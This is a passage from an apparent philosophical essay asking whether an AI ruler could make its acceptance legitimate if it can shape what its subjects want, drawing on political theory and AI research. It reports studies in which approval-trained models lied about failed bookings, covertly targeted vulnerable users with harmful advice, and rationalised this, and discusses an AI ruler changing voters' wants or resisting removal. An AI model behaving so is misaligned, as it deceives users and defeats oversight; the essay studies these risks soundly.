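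Cozzaglio and Greene also argue that Williams isn't entitled to his objection. He is a political realist, and realists want to derive standards for politics from politics itself, not from morality. If he says that rulers are wrong to use power to influence beliefs, he is relying on morality. If he says that power which produces its own acceptance is incompatible with a political relationship, he is assuming his own account of politics, which Weber would dispute. He could say instead that such a state hasn't solved the first political question, but an indoctrinated country may be orderly.

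This argument doesn't work against someone willing to use moral premises. If a man hypnotises his aunt into giving him her house, he doesn't become its owner, and most people would say something similar about a ruler who manipulates its subjects into granting it a right to rule. Williams's defenders also deny that he was inconsistent. Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, argues that critics who find hidden moral claims in the demand have misunderstood it. Williams linked his principle to freedom in the basic sense of "not being in the power of another". Sleat (2023), in *Against Realist Ideology Critique*, thinks this appeal is justified because Williams tried to show how freedom developed as a political value.

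Cozzaglio and Greene's standard would also be too easy for an AI ruler to meet. It restrains human rulers because they have to work largely with the values their subjects already have. A dynasty may spread a flattering myth over several generations, but it can't decide what people will care about next year. If an AI ruler could, it would never need to change a policy that conflicted with the community's values, because it could change the values instead and make sure people noticed the fit. Greene's point about brutality would still hold, since a country that an AI ruler governs by persuasion is a better place to live than one it governs by force. But that is a reason to prefer persuasion to force, and doesn't give the ruler a right to control people by either.

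### Judges in their own case

Rossi thinks that realists can object to self-produced acceptance on grounds of knowledge, without relying on morality. People can't tell whether a state has solved the first political question unless they understand their society reasonably well, and power that generates its own support distorts that understanding. He suggests that ideology in apartheid South Africa may have made a kind of internal war look like ordinary government to a large part of the population. In his view, nobody should rely on the powerful to judge their own case, just as a journal editor shouldn't rely on a scholar's review of her own paper.

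Aytac and Rossi (2023), in *Ideology Critique without Morality*, explain how the fault arises. Suppose group A has power over group B and believes a story in which it deserves that power. The story is probably biased in A's favour, because people tend to accept evidence that suits their group and discount the rest, which psychologists call politically motivated reasoning. A then uses its power to spread the story to B and shield it from rival stories, and B's belief in it helps keep A in charge. Members of B are biased too, but they can't make everyone else believe their conclusions. Aytac and Rossi conclude that people should stop relying on a belief to justify a hierarchy if the hierarchy explains why the belief is widespread and the belief helps preserve the hierarchy.

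The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. Aytac and Rossi say they avoid it because they don't claim that the belief is false. One person might support absolute monarchy because of childhood lessons, and another because she read Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* and found it convincing. Only the second has a good basis for her belief. Discovering that a belief rests on indoctrination gives people some reason to withdraw support from the ruler until they hear a better justification, but it doesn't prove that the ruler is bad.

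The argument doesn't condemn all trust in authority either. A good mathematics teacher can prove Pythagoras's theorem to her pupils, so they needn't accept it because of her position, and the theorem isn't about whether teachers should be in charge. Patients can't check medical theory, but they can compare doctors' results with those of faith healers. People could trust an AI ruler in the same way if they could see its results without its help and compare them with something else. The second neighbour can't do either, because the ruler's figures are their only source of information about foreign hospitals.

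Sleat makes two objections to this reasoning that bear on an AI ruler. One is that when powerful people benefit from a belief, that is a reason to suspect it, but it doesn't show that people are unjustified in holding it. Everyone at the top of a hierarchy benefits from the ideas that support it, so if suspicion were enough, every hierarchy would fail. Aytac and Rossi accept that their test might discredit the beliefs behind many states, companies and families. But a test that every government fails can't help people choose between governments, and an AI ruler with final power would presumably fail it however well it ruled.

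Sleat also argues that a charge of motivated reasoning makes sense only if the resulting belief is false. When parents refuse to believe that their child takes drugs, others put it down to motivated reasoning because the evidence shows that the child does. On this view, Aytac and Rossi could criticise a ruler's story in this way only by showing that it is mistaken, which is difficult when the story concerns values. Sleat's condition seems too strong, because people can lack good grounds for a true belief. A scholar's review of her own paper may be accurate, but the editor would still be wrong to rely on it without checking.

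His point about suspicion is better, and the best response is probably to treat the principle as a matter of degree. The more a belief depends on the ruler's influence, and the less anyone has been able to challenge it, the less it supports the ruler's claim.

An AI ruler raises a difficulty that none of them discusses. Humans are prone to motivated reasoning, but an AI system might not be. A system with no wish to stay in power would have no reason to favour its own case. Its subjects would need to know this, though, and learning it only from the ruler would be circular. Bentham's Bulldog's requirement of strong evidence about a system's aims before it receives power would help. The system couldn't have used that power to produce the evidence, though the evidence might be out of date if the system changes.

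### Acceptance as a side effect

Aytac, writing before the joint article, agrees that Williams's principle concerns knowledge, but denies that it can identify domination, as Williams wanted it to. He imagines a ruler whose discrimination against outsiders leads the insiders to share an identity with her, and they support her for that reason alone. Her power has produced their acceptance, so under the principle it doesn't count. Yet she has coerced only the outsiders. Aytac compares the insiders to a woman who feels safer after a police officer arrests a violent man, and starts taking foolish risks at night. The officer's power has given her a false belief, but he hasn't coerced her.

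Aytac therefore suggests that acceptance should fail to count only if the ruler's power is its sole cause and the ruler exercises that power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept it. Acceptance produced by censorship would still fail to count, because readers of a censored newspaper lack information that the rulers have, and the rulers can exploit this. The insiders' ruler may be as biased as they are, so Aytac sees no such inequality between them.

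Under an AI ruler, far fewer side effects would be innocent in this way. A system that models its subjects well would probably foresee that favouring residents over migrants would make the residents loyal, and it could keep favouring them for that reason. Aytac's revision also addresses only whether the ruler dominates the insiders. Their support is still a poor guide to whether it rules well, because they would have supported it just as much if it had governed badly.

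### Persuasion without threats

Williams's principle concerns coercive power, and an AI ruler might win people over without threatening anyone. If it made lessons praising it compulsory, the principle would clearly apply. Aytac points out that indoctrination at school ultimately depends on force, since the state can punish parents who keep their children at home. But suppose the ruler offers a free AI companion that people can use or ignore, and its users gradually grow fonder of the ruler. Unless the ruler banned rival companions, nobody has coerced them, so their acceptance would count on a narrow reading of the principle.

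Rossi thinks that Williams's emphasis on coercion is misleading and that the principle should apply to all political power. If the trouble is that the powerful judge their own case, it makes little difference whether they get others to accept the verdict by threats or by charm. This version of the principle best suits an AI ruler, but it is very broad. Any ruler that speaks to its subjects influences them to some degree, and a ruler that never explained itself would hardly be better.

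The strongest test of the broad version is a ruler that persuades people with sound arguments. Newey distinguishes justification from what he calls a power loop, in which an authority's attempt to legitimate itself is also an exercise of its power. Proving a theorem normally involves no power loop, because the audience can follow each step without taking the speaker's word for anything. If an AI ruler persuaded its subjects with an argument of this kind, it would have produced their acceptance, but there would be nothing wrong with that acceptance. They would have good reasons for it, and would still have them after learning who supplied them.

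Unlike proofs, most political arguments depend on facts, and if the ruler collects the statistics, its subjects can't check those facts. The arguments may also be too complicated for people to follow, in which case people are back to trusting the ruler. Even when every claim is true and easy to understand, the ruler chooses which claims people hear. A barrister who tells a jury nothing but the truth can still win a bad case if the other side has no barrister. So an argument from the ruler can support its claim to rule only if somebody else has had a fair chance to answer it. Human critics might find it hard to answer an AI ruler even with complete freedom of speech, because it would be much more capable than they are.

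The comparison with medical consent suggests that the broad version needs a limit. Surgeons routinely persuade patients to have operations, and are often paid to perform them, but the consent is valid if the surgeons told the truth and the patients could have sought a second opinion. Consent can be valid even when it is given for poor reasons. Someone who buys a bad car without looking at it has still bought it. This is a problem for Rossi's approach, because showing that people have weak grounds for believing in a ruler's right to rule doesn't show that they haven't granted it that right. To show that, a critic has to say that the ruler deceived or manipulated them, and that a right obtained in this way is void. That is a moral claim, and realists like Rossi want to do without it.

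A ruler that shapes what people want also has an influence over their judgment that surgeons lack. A patient decides whether an operation is worthwhile by her own idea of a good life. If the surgeon had brought her up, chosen her schoolbooks and taught her what to want from her body, a second opinion would protect her less, because she would judge both opinions by standards he had given her. Her parents gave her standards too, and this doesn't invalidate her consent to operations. The difference seems to be that her parents weren't asking for her consent and weren't the only influence on her.

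### The drug in the drawer

Suppose the surgeon owns a drug that makes patients agree to anything, but has never used it. A patient who agrees after an honest conversation has surely consented. So a ruler's unused power to shape what people want doesn't cancel their acceptance, though using it might. The unused power does make acceptance harder for others to interpret, because the patient's signature would look the same if the surgeon had drugged her.

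Government is ongoing, unlike an operation, so people need to be able to withdraw their agreement. A patient can change her mind until she is given the anaesthetic. If the surgeon could use the drug whenever she began to have doubts, her freedom to change her mind would depend on his good behaviour. Pettit's theory is about this kind of dependence.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests and opinions of the people it affects. In later work, he describes it instead as interference they don't control. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave does as he likes only because the master lets him. Aytac notes that Williams seems to treat domination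 as something rulers actually do, whereas for Pettit it is enough that they could. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, including shaping people's desires in ways that bypass their reason. A ruler that could do this whenever it chose would therefore dominate its subjects even if it never did.

Pettit supports this view with an argument against Isaiah Berlin, who defended the idea that freedom is simply the absence of interference. In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), Pettit starts from a point on which they agree. Hobbes had held that a person is free if nothing stops her from doing what she wants. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to want to stay in his cell. Since nobody becomes free by adapting her wants, Berlin concluded that freedom depends on how many doors are open to a person, including doors she doesn't want to go through.

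Pettit's next example against Berlin is a door with a doorkeeper, who will close it if he dislikes the woman who wants to go through. She flatters him, and he leaves it open. If freedom requires only open doors, her flattery has made her free. Pettit thinks this is as absurd as saying that the prisoner has freed himself by growing fond of his cell, because in both cases the person has only adjusted to somebody else's power. In his view, she is free only if the door is open and the doorkeeper cannot close it at will.

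Both parts of the argument apply to the AI ruler. Someone who has stopped minding that she can't contest a planning decision is no freer than she was when she minded. And if the ruler leaves people's wants alone only while those people are agreeable, they depend on its goodwill, like the woman who flatters the doorkeeper.

Pettit thinks a powerful government can rule without dominating its people if they can effectively contest its laws. Regular votes on whether to keep an AI ruler might give people this kind of control, but not if the ruler can change what voters want, because it could then control the vote. A power to shape wants is more damaging than most other powers a ruler might hold in reserve, because it threatens the popular control that would otherwise make those powers acceptable.

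### Friendly masters

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more intelligent than humans in almost every field. He starts with a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if people are lucky, such machines might keep them as pets. Much work on AI safety tries to ensure that the machines would be kind. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets, and that people would have a strong incentive to please such a system in case it stopped being kind.

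He considers a system that asks people what they want and does it, as a civil service might. Such a system would listen to reasons, but on Pettit's view people must also be able to stop a government whose reasons don't convince them, if necessary by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat attempts to limit its power. If so, only its own wishes would protect people from it.

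Sparrow's boldest claim is that people would be unfree even under a system that was certain never to want to harm them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, they would be free only if the system were unable to act against their interests, perhaps because its design made it impossible for it to want to. He doubts that anyone could build such a system, and warns that fixed motives might include a mistaken idea of people's interests. He admits that the case stretches ordinary ideas of freedom and possibility to their limits. It is hard to see much difference between a system that is guaranteed never to want something and one that cannot want it, which poses some difficulty for a theory that makes people's freedom depend on that difference.

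Sparrow also assumes that the system could resist removal. Sparrow's argument doesn't rule out a ruler that would step down if it lost a vote, which is what the defender of a consent-based check proposes. But such a ruler might still be able to make sure it never lost.

### Does the probability matter?

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer had already criticised Pettit in separate 2008 essays in *Republicanism and Political Theory*. They defend the idea that freedom is the absence of interference, but they measure it by the combinations of actions open to a person. A woman who has to flatter the doorkeeper can go through the door, but she can't both go through it and refuse to flatter him. They can explain her loss of freedom by the probability that he would close the door if she stopped flattering him, without saying that his unused power itself makes her less free.

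Kramer illustrates the point with a gentle giant. The giant is much stronger and cleverer than everyone else in his community and could rule them if he wished, but he has no desire to and lives alone in the hills. Pettit would have to say that the giant dominates his neighbours. Kramer thinks it makes more sense to say they are as free as they would be without him, since there is almost no chance he will interfere.

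Probability seems to matter. Suppose one AI ruler has an even chance of changing the wants of anyone who criticises it, and another has a one-in-a-million chance. Both would dominate their subjects in Pettit's sense, but almost everyone would prefer to live under the second, and would be right to give its referendums more weight. Another objection, made in Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), is that on Pettit's view nobody is ever free from domination, because a large enough group of neighbours could always combine to oppress them. Defenders of Pettit can reply that a crowd can't do anything until it has organised itself. An AI ruler wouldn't have to organise itself first, so Simpson's objection does less to excuse it.

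Carter and Kramer's theory has its own weakness when a ruler interferes with what people want. They count someone as free to do a thing if others don't prevent her from doing it, whether or not she wants to. A voter whose wants the ruler has changed can still vote against it. On a strict reading, then, the ruler might not have reduced her freedom at all, and changing her wants would have to be wrong for some other reason. Someone who agrees with them about probability can avoid this result by following Pettit in treating the manipulation of wants as interference, and then asking how likely it is.

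The ruler's subjects would find the likelihood hard to estimate. The giant's neighbours can see that he stays in the hills, and would notice if he came down and started giving orders. People whose wants had changed might not notice anything. A ruler that had skilfully changed people's wants could have subjects as contented, and a record as clean, as one that had never interfered. To put the risk at one in a million, somebody would have to inspect the system without depending on it for information, and know how a ruler might change what people want.

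## How could life under an AI ruler change what people want?

Estimating that risk requires explaining how a ruler could change people's wants, and some theorists have doubted that rulers can do this at all. The British social theorist Steven Lukes regarded shaping people's wants as the highest form of power, but Elster thought that rulers could seldom do it on purpose.

### Lukes against Elster

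Lukes (2005), in the enlarged edition of his 1974 book *Power*, distinguishes three kinds of power. Suppose a factory pollutes a town. The owner may win when the council votes on cleaner chimneys, or use his influence to keep the council from voting on them. Or the townspeople may never have thought of asking for clean air, so there is no visible conflict. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who studied New Haven in the 1950s, measured power by who got their way in open disputes. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added control of the agenda, but they still looked for people with a grievance. Lukes calls influence over wants the third dimension of power, and thinks it is the most effective kind because it keeps people from having grievances in the first place.

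Referendums limit an AI ruler's power to override objections, and a right to force a vote would limit its control of the agenda, but neither helps if people have no objection to raise.

Elster asked which of two claims Lukes was making. Lukes might have meant that subjects have submissive wants because those wants benefit their rulers, but the benefit doesn't explain how the wants arose unless some feedback mechanism connects the two. Or he might have meant that rulers produce the wants deliberately. Elster found this implausible because he thought such states of mind were "essentially by-products", which people can't bring about by trying. For example, trying hard to fall asleep keeps a person awake, and a ruler who orders his subjects to adore him gets applause without adoration.

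Lukes replies that nobody has shown resignation or devotion to be states of this kind. He adds that power can shape what people want without anyone intending it, and that a feedback mechanism may exist. But he accepts that a critic needs evidence, and can't infer manipulation just because a ruler benefits from people's resignation.

A far more capable ruler would weaken both halves of Elster's objection. Trying to produce a state of mind defeats itself mainly when the person trying is also the target, or when the target notices. An insomniac can't will herself to sleep, but a doctor can give her a pill. Human propaganda is easy to notice, partly because a ministry sends much the same message to everyone and learns little about how each listener reacts. A system that talked to each subject separately and adjusted its messages to her answers could be much harder to catch. Developers also now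 deliberately build the feedback mechanism that Elster said was missing. When they train a system on people's approval, they strengthen whatever behaviour raised approval, even if it did so by changing what people want and nobody intended that.

Elster was right to ask for the mechanism by which people's wants change. Three are plausible under an AI ruler: people may adapt without anyone planning it, a system that seeks approval may change their wants as a side effect, or the ruler may set out to persuade them.

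### Adaptation that nobody plans

An AI ruler could change people's wants just by doing its job. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) brings together research on how preferences change in ordinary life. People tend to prefer activities they find easy, they get better at what they practise, and they often come to like what they are already doing. Suppose a woman used to spend her evenings on a local planning committee, and the ruler takes over planning. After ten years she has forgotten the regulations and would find the meetings exhausting, so she might not want her seat back if someone offered it.

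Losing skills can also make people worse at judging the ruler. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where AI systems mark up every scan. Junior radiologists learn to read scans the way the system does, while senior ones lose their unaided skill and catch fewer of its mistakes. The doctors confirm the system's suggestions and the system learns from their confirmations, so their agreement becomes weaker and weaker evidence that either is right. Researchers have warned since at least the 1990s of a similar loss of skill among pilots who rely heavily on autopilot. A citizens' panel whose members had learned about good government from an AI ruler's past decisions would be in much the same position as the radiologists.

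*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this process for whole societies. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that depends on its citizens' labour has to keep them reasonably healthy and willing to work, even if elections are weak. If AI systems take over these roles one by one, institutions lose that reason to respond to people, even though nobody has seized power and elections continue. Depending on an AI ruler makes it harder to remove, and also gives people a motive to stop wanting its removal, because it is unpleasant to want something that would close the hospitals.

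People who grow up under an AI ruler would not have to adapt to it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that preferences change over time, including the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's argument that people's core values reflect the conditions of their early lives, so a society's values shift as younger people replace older ones. In the referendum that the ruler won with 92%, suppose again that two in five voters remembered human government, and that the ruler had the support of four-fifths of them and all the younger voters. If the share who remember falls to one in five, support rises to 96% without anyone changing their mind.

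But Inglehart's work also gives a reason to doubt that younger people would be so content. He found that generations raised in prosperity and security tended to care more about self-expression and having a say, because they could take food and safety for granted. If an AI ruler governed well, the generation raised under it might therefore want it gone. Trivedi and colleagues similarly expect people to resist or withdraw from an arrangement they come to see as illegitimate, which can happen when decisions bypass public deliberation.

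The anthropologist James Scott doubted that subordinate people come to accept their position. He studied slaves, serfs and untouchables, and argued that most of them only pretended to accept it, to stay safe. They rebelled often and nearly always failed, which suggests that they could imagine a different order and were, if anything, too hopeful about achieving it. Lukes answers that Scott's evidence comes mostly from harsh systems. Scott himself thought that coercion tends to protect people from believing in what they are forced to do, because the threat is reason enough for their obedience. The subjects of a mild AI ruler would lack that protection. Scott also allowed that people might come to accept their position where they have nowhere to talk freely, as in some prisons and thought-reform camps. An AI ruler with assistants in every home might come close to that condition without cruelty,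 if people stopped saying certain things in front of the assistants.

### When approval is the goal

A ruler that seeks approval can earn it by improving its service or by changing the standard people judge it by. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why a system might change the standard.

The standard model of an AI system that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number measuring how good the result was. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over a number of steps, called its horizon. The model assumes that the rule for giving rewards never changes. If the rewards represent a person's wants, the model also assumes that her wants never change.

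Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. They add a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers everything that affects how she rates things, including her wants, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can now change θ as well as the world. Leaving out the situation for simplicity, write R(a, θ) for the rating that a person in state θ gives to action a. If the system takes actions a₁ to aₙ while the person passes through states θ₁ to θₙ, and each action counts according to how she rates it at the time, the system's total is

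R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + … + R(aₙ, θₙ).

The system can raise the total by choosing actions that change later values of θ, even though this looks like a reasonable way to serve somebody.

In their main example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob has two possible states. In his natural state he hates this material and rates it −100. Seeing it puts him in the influenced state, in which he rates it +100, and if the system stops, he returns to his natural state. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0. If the system shows him the material at all n steps, its total is

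−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2).

Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist loses the system 100 over one step and breaks even over two. Over any longer horizon, the system does best by turning him into one and keeping him that way, although he didn't want this at the start. Nobody has programmed it to deceive him, and by the end he is satisfied.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for people whose wants can change in only one direction. If the system can get a higher long-run average rating from the changed person than it ever could from the original one, it will change her if it plans far enough ahead, however unhappy the change makes her at first. Suppose an AI ruler governing as well as possible would get a yearly rating of 6 out of 10 from people who want a human to argue with, and 7 from people who no longer care. If getting people to stop caring lowered its ratings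 by 15 points in total, it would make up the loss in 15 years and be 15 points ahead after 30.

Shortening a system's planning horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. It rules out slow forms of influence and removes the incentive for others, but it also leaves their long-term drawbacks out of the system's planning. A system that plans one step ahead will offer clickbait because people click on it, while one that plans further ahead may predict that clickbait will make people trust its recommendations less.

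The obvious remedy is to choose more carefully which of Bob's ratings should count, those from before he changed or those from after. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose.

| Notion | Whose ratings count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | The system may change her wants to ones that are easier to satisfy |
| Final | Hers at the end, applied to everything before | The system has an even stronger reason to change her wants |
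| Initial | Hers at the start | The system may hold her to wants she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have given at each stage without the system | The system can't help her wants improve beyond that, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, but the system may not alter the course of her wants | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
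| Myopic | Hers now, one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less useful |
| Privileged | Those of one state that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to decide which state is correct |
| Unambiguous improvement | Those of every state she could reach, all of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

They find that each notion either gives the system a reason to influence people in ways they wouldn't want or makes it so cautious that it is of little use. Even the initial notion, which seems safe, fails in an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's great ambition is to be a poet, but a poet's life would make him miserable. A system that served his initial wants would push him into poetry and keep him there long after he wanted to stop.

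A referendum on an AI ruler resembles the final notion, because voters judge the whole period of rule by the wants they have on polling day. In Bob's case, judging this way makes influence worthwhile for the system even over a single step, because by the time he gives his rating he likes what it did. Frequent votes might not help either. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that regularly asked Bob what he wanted could still keep him influenced, because the influenced Bob would ask for more of the same. Votes held before the ruler had much influence would count for more, since most voters would still have their old wants.

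This is also why the threat of dismissal might fail to discipline an AI ruler. A ruler that wants to stay in office has a reason to win approval in the easiest way, and changing the standard people judge it by may be easier than meeting that standard.

We can't tell from the mathematics alone that changing people's wants is bad. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. Bob might hate his first weeks of learning the piano and later be grateful for them, in which case a system that always respected his first reaction would serve him badly. To condemn the conspiracy system but approve of the piano teacher, we need to consider something besides the ratings, such as whether what Bob learned is true or how he came to change.

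Their definition of influence raises another problem when applied to government. In their sense, a system influences a person if her wants develop differently from how they would have developed had it done nothing. It is easy to imagine a film recommender doing nothing, but hard to say what doing nothing would mean for a ruler that runs the schools and the courts, because closing the schools would also change what people want. Newey's doubt about Williams's test, that nothing determines which alternative history to compare with the real one, applies here too.

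The examples are deliberately simple. They show that a system could gain by changing what people want, but they assume it knows how its actions affect those wants. Experiments are needed to find out whether a real system would discover such a strategy.

### What training on approval has produced

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely, and retrained it in rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users played by other language models, the users gave some of its answers a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained it to produce more of what the users had liked.

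Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model was asked to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the failure and couldn't see it for themselves, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement. It agreed with political opinions, however extreme. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the risks, which made them much more likely to go ahead. The researchers designed this last simulation so that users enjoyed the experience and gave better ratings afterwards, which they admit is unrealistic.

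The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward bad advice. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves, and gave them harmful advice while treating everyone else properly. A random sample of a hundred conversations would be expected to include only about two of the bad ones. Standard tests for flattery and abusive language often found the retrained models no worse than before. Adding ordinary safety training improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes left the retrained model with subtler forms of manipulation.

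They also let the model write out its reasoning where users couldn't see it. Some of this reasoning looked like a plan to manipulate, but more often the model argued that the rewarded behaviour was good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning, which means that an AI system may share the bias that Rossi and Aytac find in powerful people. If inspectors asked a ruler that had learned from approval to explain itself, it might give a sincere-sounding defence of whatever had kept its approval high, so they would learn little by relying on its explanations.

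How much this applies to an AI ruler is debatable. The model was small, even by the standards of 2024, and the users were simulated. The researchers had a system write the vulnerable users' descriptions and told it to make them seem gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. That probably made them easier to spot than real people would be, though a ruler would have years of information about each person. More importantly, most of the behaviour didn't change what users wanted. Lying about a booking gives the user a false belief, like the second neighbour's belief about foreign hospitals, and flattery gives people what they already want. Only the undecided users came close to having their preferences shaped, and the experiment didn't follow them long enough to show whether a new want would last.

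Real users have since produced a milder version of the same effect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of the mistake, explained that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Tests before release had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the model, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

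*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than other people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This changed what people were inclined to do about a single conflict after a short exchange, which is some distance from changing what a country wants over thirty years. But it does suggest that a system trained on approval could exploit the gap between what people approve of and what serves them.

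### Could a superintelligence steer opinion anywhere?

A ruler might also set out to change people's wants. It might do so because it has a goal of its own that its dismissal would interrupt, or because it obeys a small group who want to stay in charge. Or it might mean well and conclude that people would be happier if they stopped worrying about who governs them.

Some writers on AI risk think that a superintelligent system could change people's desires at will. They think it could bring about any political result without breaking a law, so that elections would continue but would no longer matter. They argue that persuasion is a skill, that some people are much better at it than others, and that nothing suggests the best human persuader is near the limit. Experiments can measure how well current systems persuade people, but even a strong result would leave open how far the skill can go.

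An AI ruler's power to change what people want may be limited. Some commitments may not shift under any argument, however intelligent the ruler, just as a brilliant chess player can't win from a position with no winning move. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: passing wants, practical goals, a sense of who one is, and general values. The outer layers can change within an hour, but values tend to persist. They also report that making a choice changes people's preferences most when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. On this evidence, a ruler could probably change what people think of a new tax more easily than whether they want to be free.

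A ruler can influence people in ways that a persuader can't. It can decide what schools teach, which options exist and who meets whom. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which simple bots encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and cooperation rose across the whole group without the bots having to win an argument. A ruler also wouldn't need to change everyone's deepest values to survive a referendum. If 55% of voters meant to dismiss it, it would have to win over a little more than one in eleven of them, and it could target those who cared least.

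A more hopeful reply is that it may be easier to move people towards what they would endorse on reflection than towards an arbitrary goal. This seems plausible for beliefs about facts, because people can test a true claim and a good argument for it against their own experience and repeat them to sceptical friends, while a ruler spreading a false claim has to keep those who know better from correcting it. If good ideas are easier to persuade people of, a ruler that wanted public support would have some reason to look for them, and rival AI systems that exposed its falsehoods would strengthen that reason.

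The reply is weaker for wants. To know what people would endorse on reflection, one has to decide what sort of reflection counts. Franklin and colleagues note that definitions of idealised preferences usually require calm, full information and plenty of time, although some people think their true preferences show in the more emotional parts of their lives. They argue that the choice depends on people's meta-preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have. A ruler could influence these too. The result might also depend on where the reflection starts. Bob endorses his new interests on reflection, but if he had never changed, he might have endorsed his old ones.

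Even if people could be led to want only things they would accept on reflection, those things might well include keeping a tolerable ruler. The ruler would only need enough people not to mind losing something that already takes up their evenings, such as a seat on a planning committee. Many people would come close to not minding even without its influence.

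## How far have regimes and AI systems been shown to change what people want?

No population has lived under an AI ruler, so the evidence on how far one could change what people want is indirect. It comes from governments that have controlled schools and news for decades, and from experiments in which AI systems argue with volunteers for a few minutes. Neither is a close match, because the governments were no cleverer than the people they ruled and the AI systems had no power over anyone.

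Researchers have also measured different effects. Suppose a government wants its citizens to oppose private hospitals. It might get them to believe that private hospitals kill more patients, to agree in a survey that the state should run all hospitals, or to vote for a party that would close the private ones. It might also get them to keep wanting state hospitals long after its campaign ended, even when they know the facts. Only this last group would be like the fourth neighbour, whose wants had changed. Someone with a false belief is more like the second neighbour.

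### Forty-five years of East Germany

The Allies divided Germany in 1945 without regard to what people on either side thought about the economy. East Germans then lived until 1990 under a Communist government that intervened heavily in the economy and redistributed much of what it produced. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (2005), the economists Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln used the division as a natural experiment, comparing the two populations after reunification. Easterners were more in favour of redistribution and state intervention than westerners, even after accounting for economic reasons to support these policies. The effect was especially strong among older easterners, who had lived under Communism for longer. The researchers calculated that the two populations' views would take one to two generations to converge.

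*Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar, 2023) found that East and West Germans still differed over what the state should do 27 years after reunification. The gap had narrowed, but it was narrowing more slowly than before. People born after reunification seem to have picked up some of the difference from their families. Strictly speaking, the surveys measured policy attitudes rather than wants. But passing opinions don't usually last for 27 years and reach the next generation, so this is probably the best evidence that life under a regime can lastingly change what people want.

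It is much less clear how the regime did it. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the 2005 paper, mentions indoctrination in schools as one possible cause. East Germans might also have got used to a state that provided for them, or learned that they liked it. Job losses in the east after reunification could have had an effect too. Elster would give weight to a want that came from learning and distrust one that came from habit, but the two populations' survey answers don't show which it was.

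The East German regime also failed to produce the loyalty it most needed. In the autumn of 1989 hundreds of thousands of East Germans marched against it, and in March 1990 the largest share of voters chose an alliance that promised quick reunification. After four decades of state-run schools and newspapers, many people wanted what a socialist state provides, but they didn't want the people who ran it. An AI ruler might likewise find it easier to change what people want from a government than to win their loyalty. But East Germans could compare their lives with those of West Germans. If an AI ruler governed for long enough, or in enough countries, its subjects might have nobody to compare themselves with.

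### New textbooks in China

The German comparison covers everything about life under a regime, while *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) isolates one part of it, the content of school lessons. Between 2004 and 2010 China introduced new politics textbooks in its senior high schools, a few provinces at a time. The government said openly that it wanted to shape students' beliefs. It wanted them to trust officials as servants of the law, take part in politics without challenging one-party rule, see the limits of free markets, feel part of a multi-ethnic nation and care about the environment.

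When a province switched, students entering high school that year used the new books for three years, while those a year ahead kept the old ones. In 2013 the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates, some of whom had used the old books and some the new, and compared them using a method called difference in differences. For example, if trust in officials rose by five points from one entering class to the next in a province that switched, and by one point in a province that didn't, the researchers would attribute the other four points to the textbooks. This assumes that the two provinces would otherwise have changed alike.

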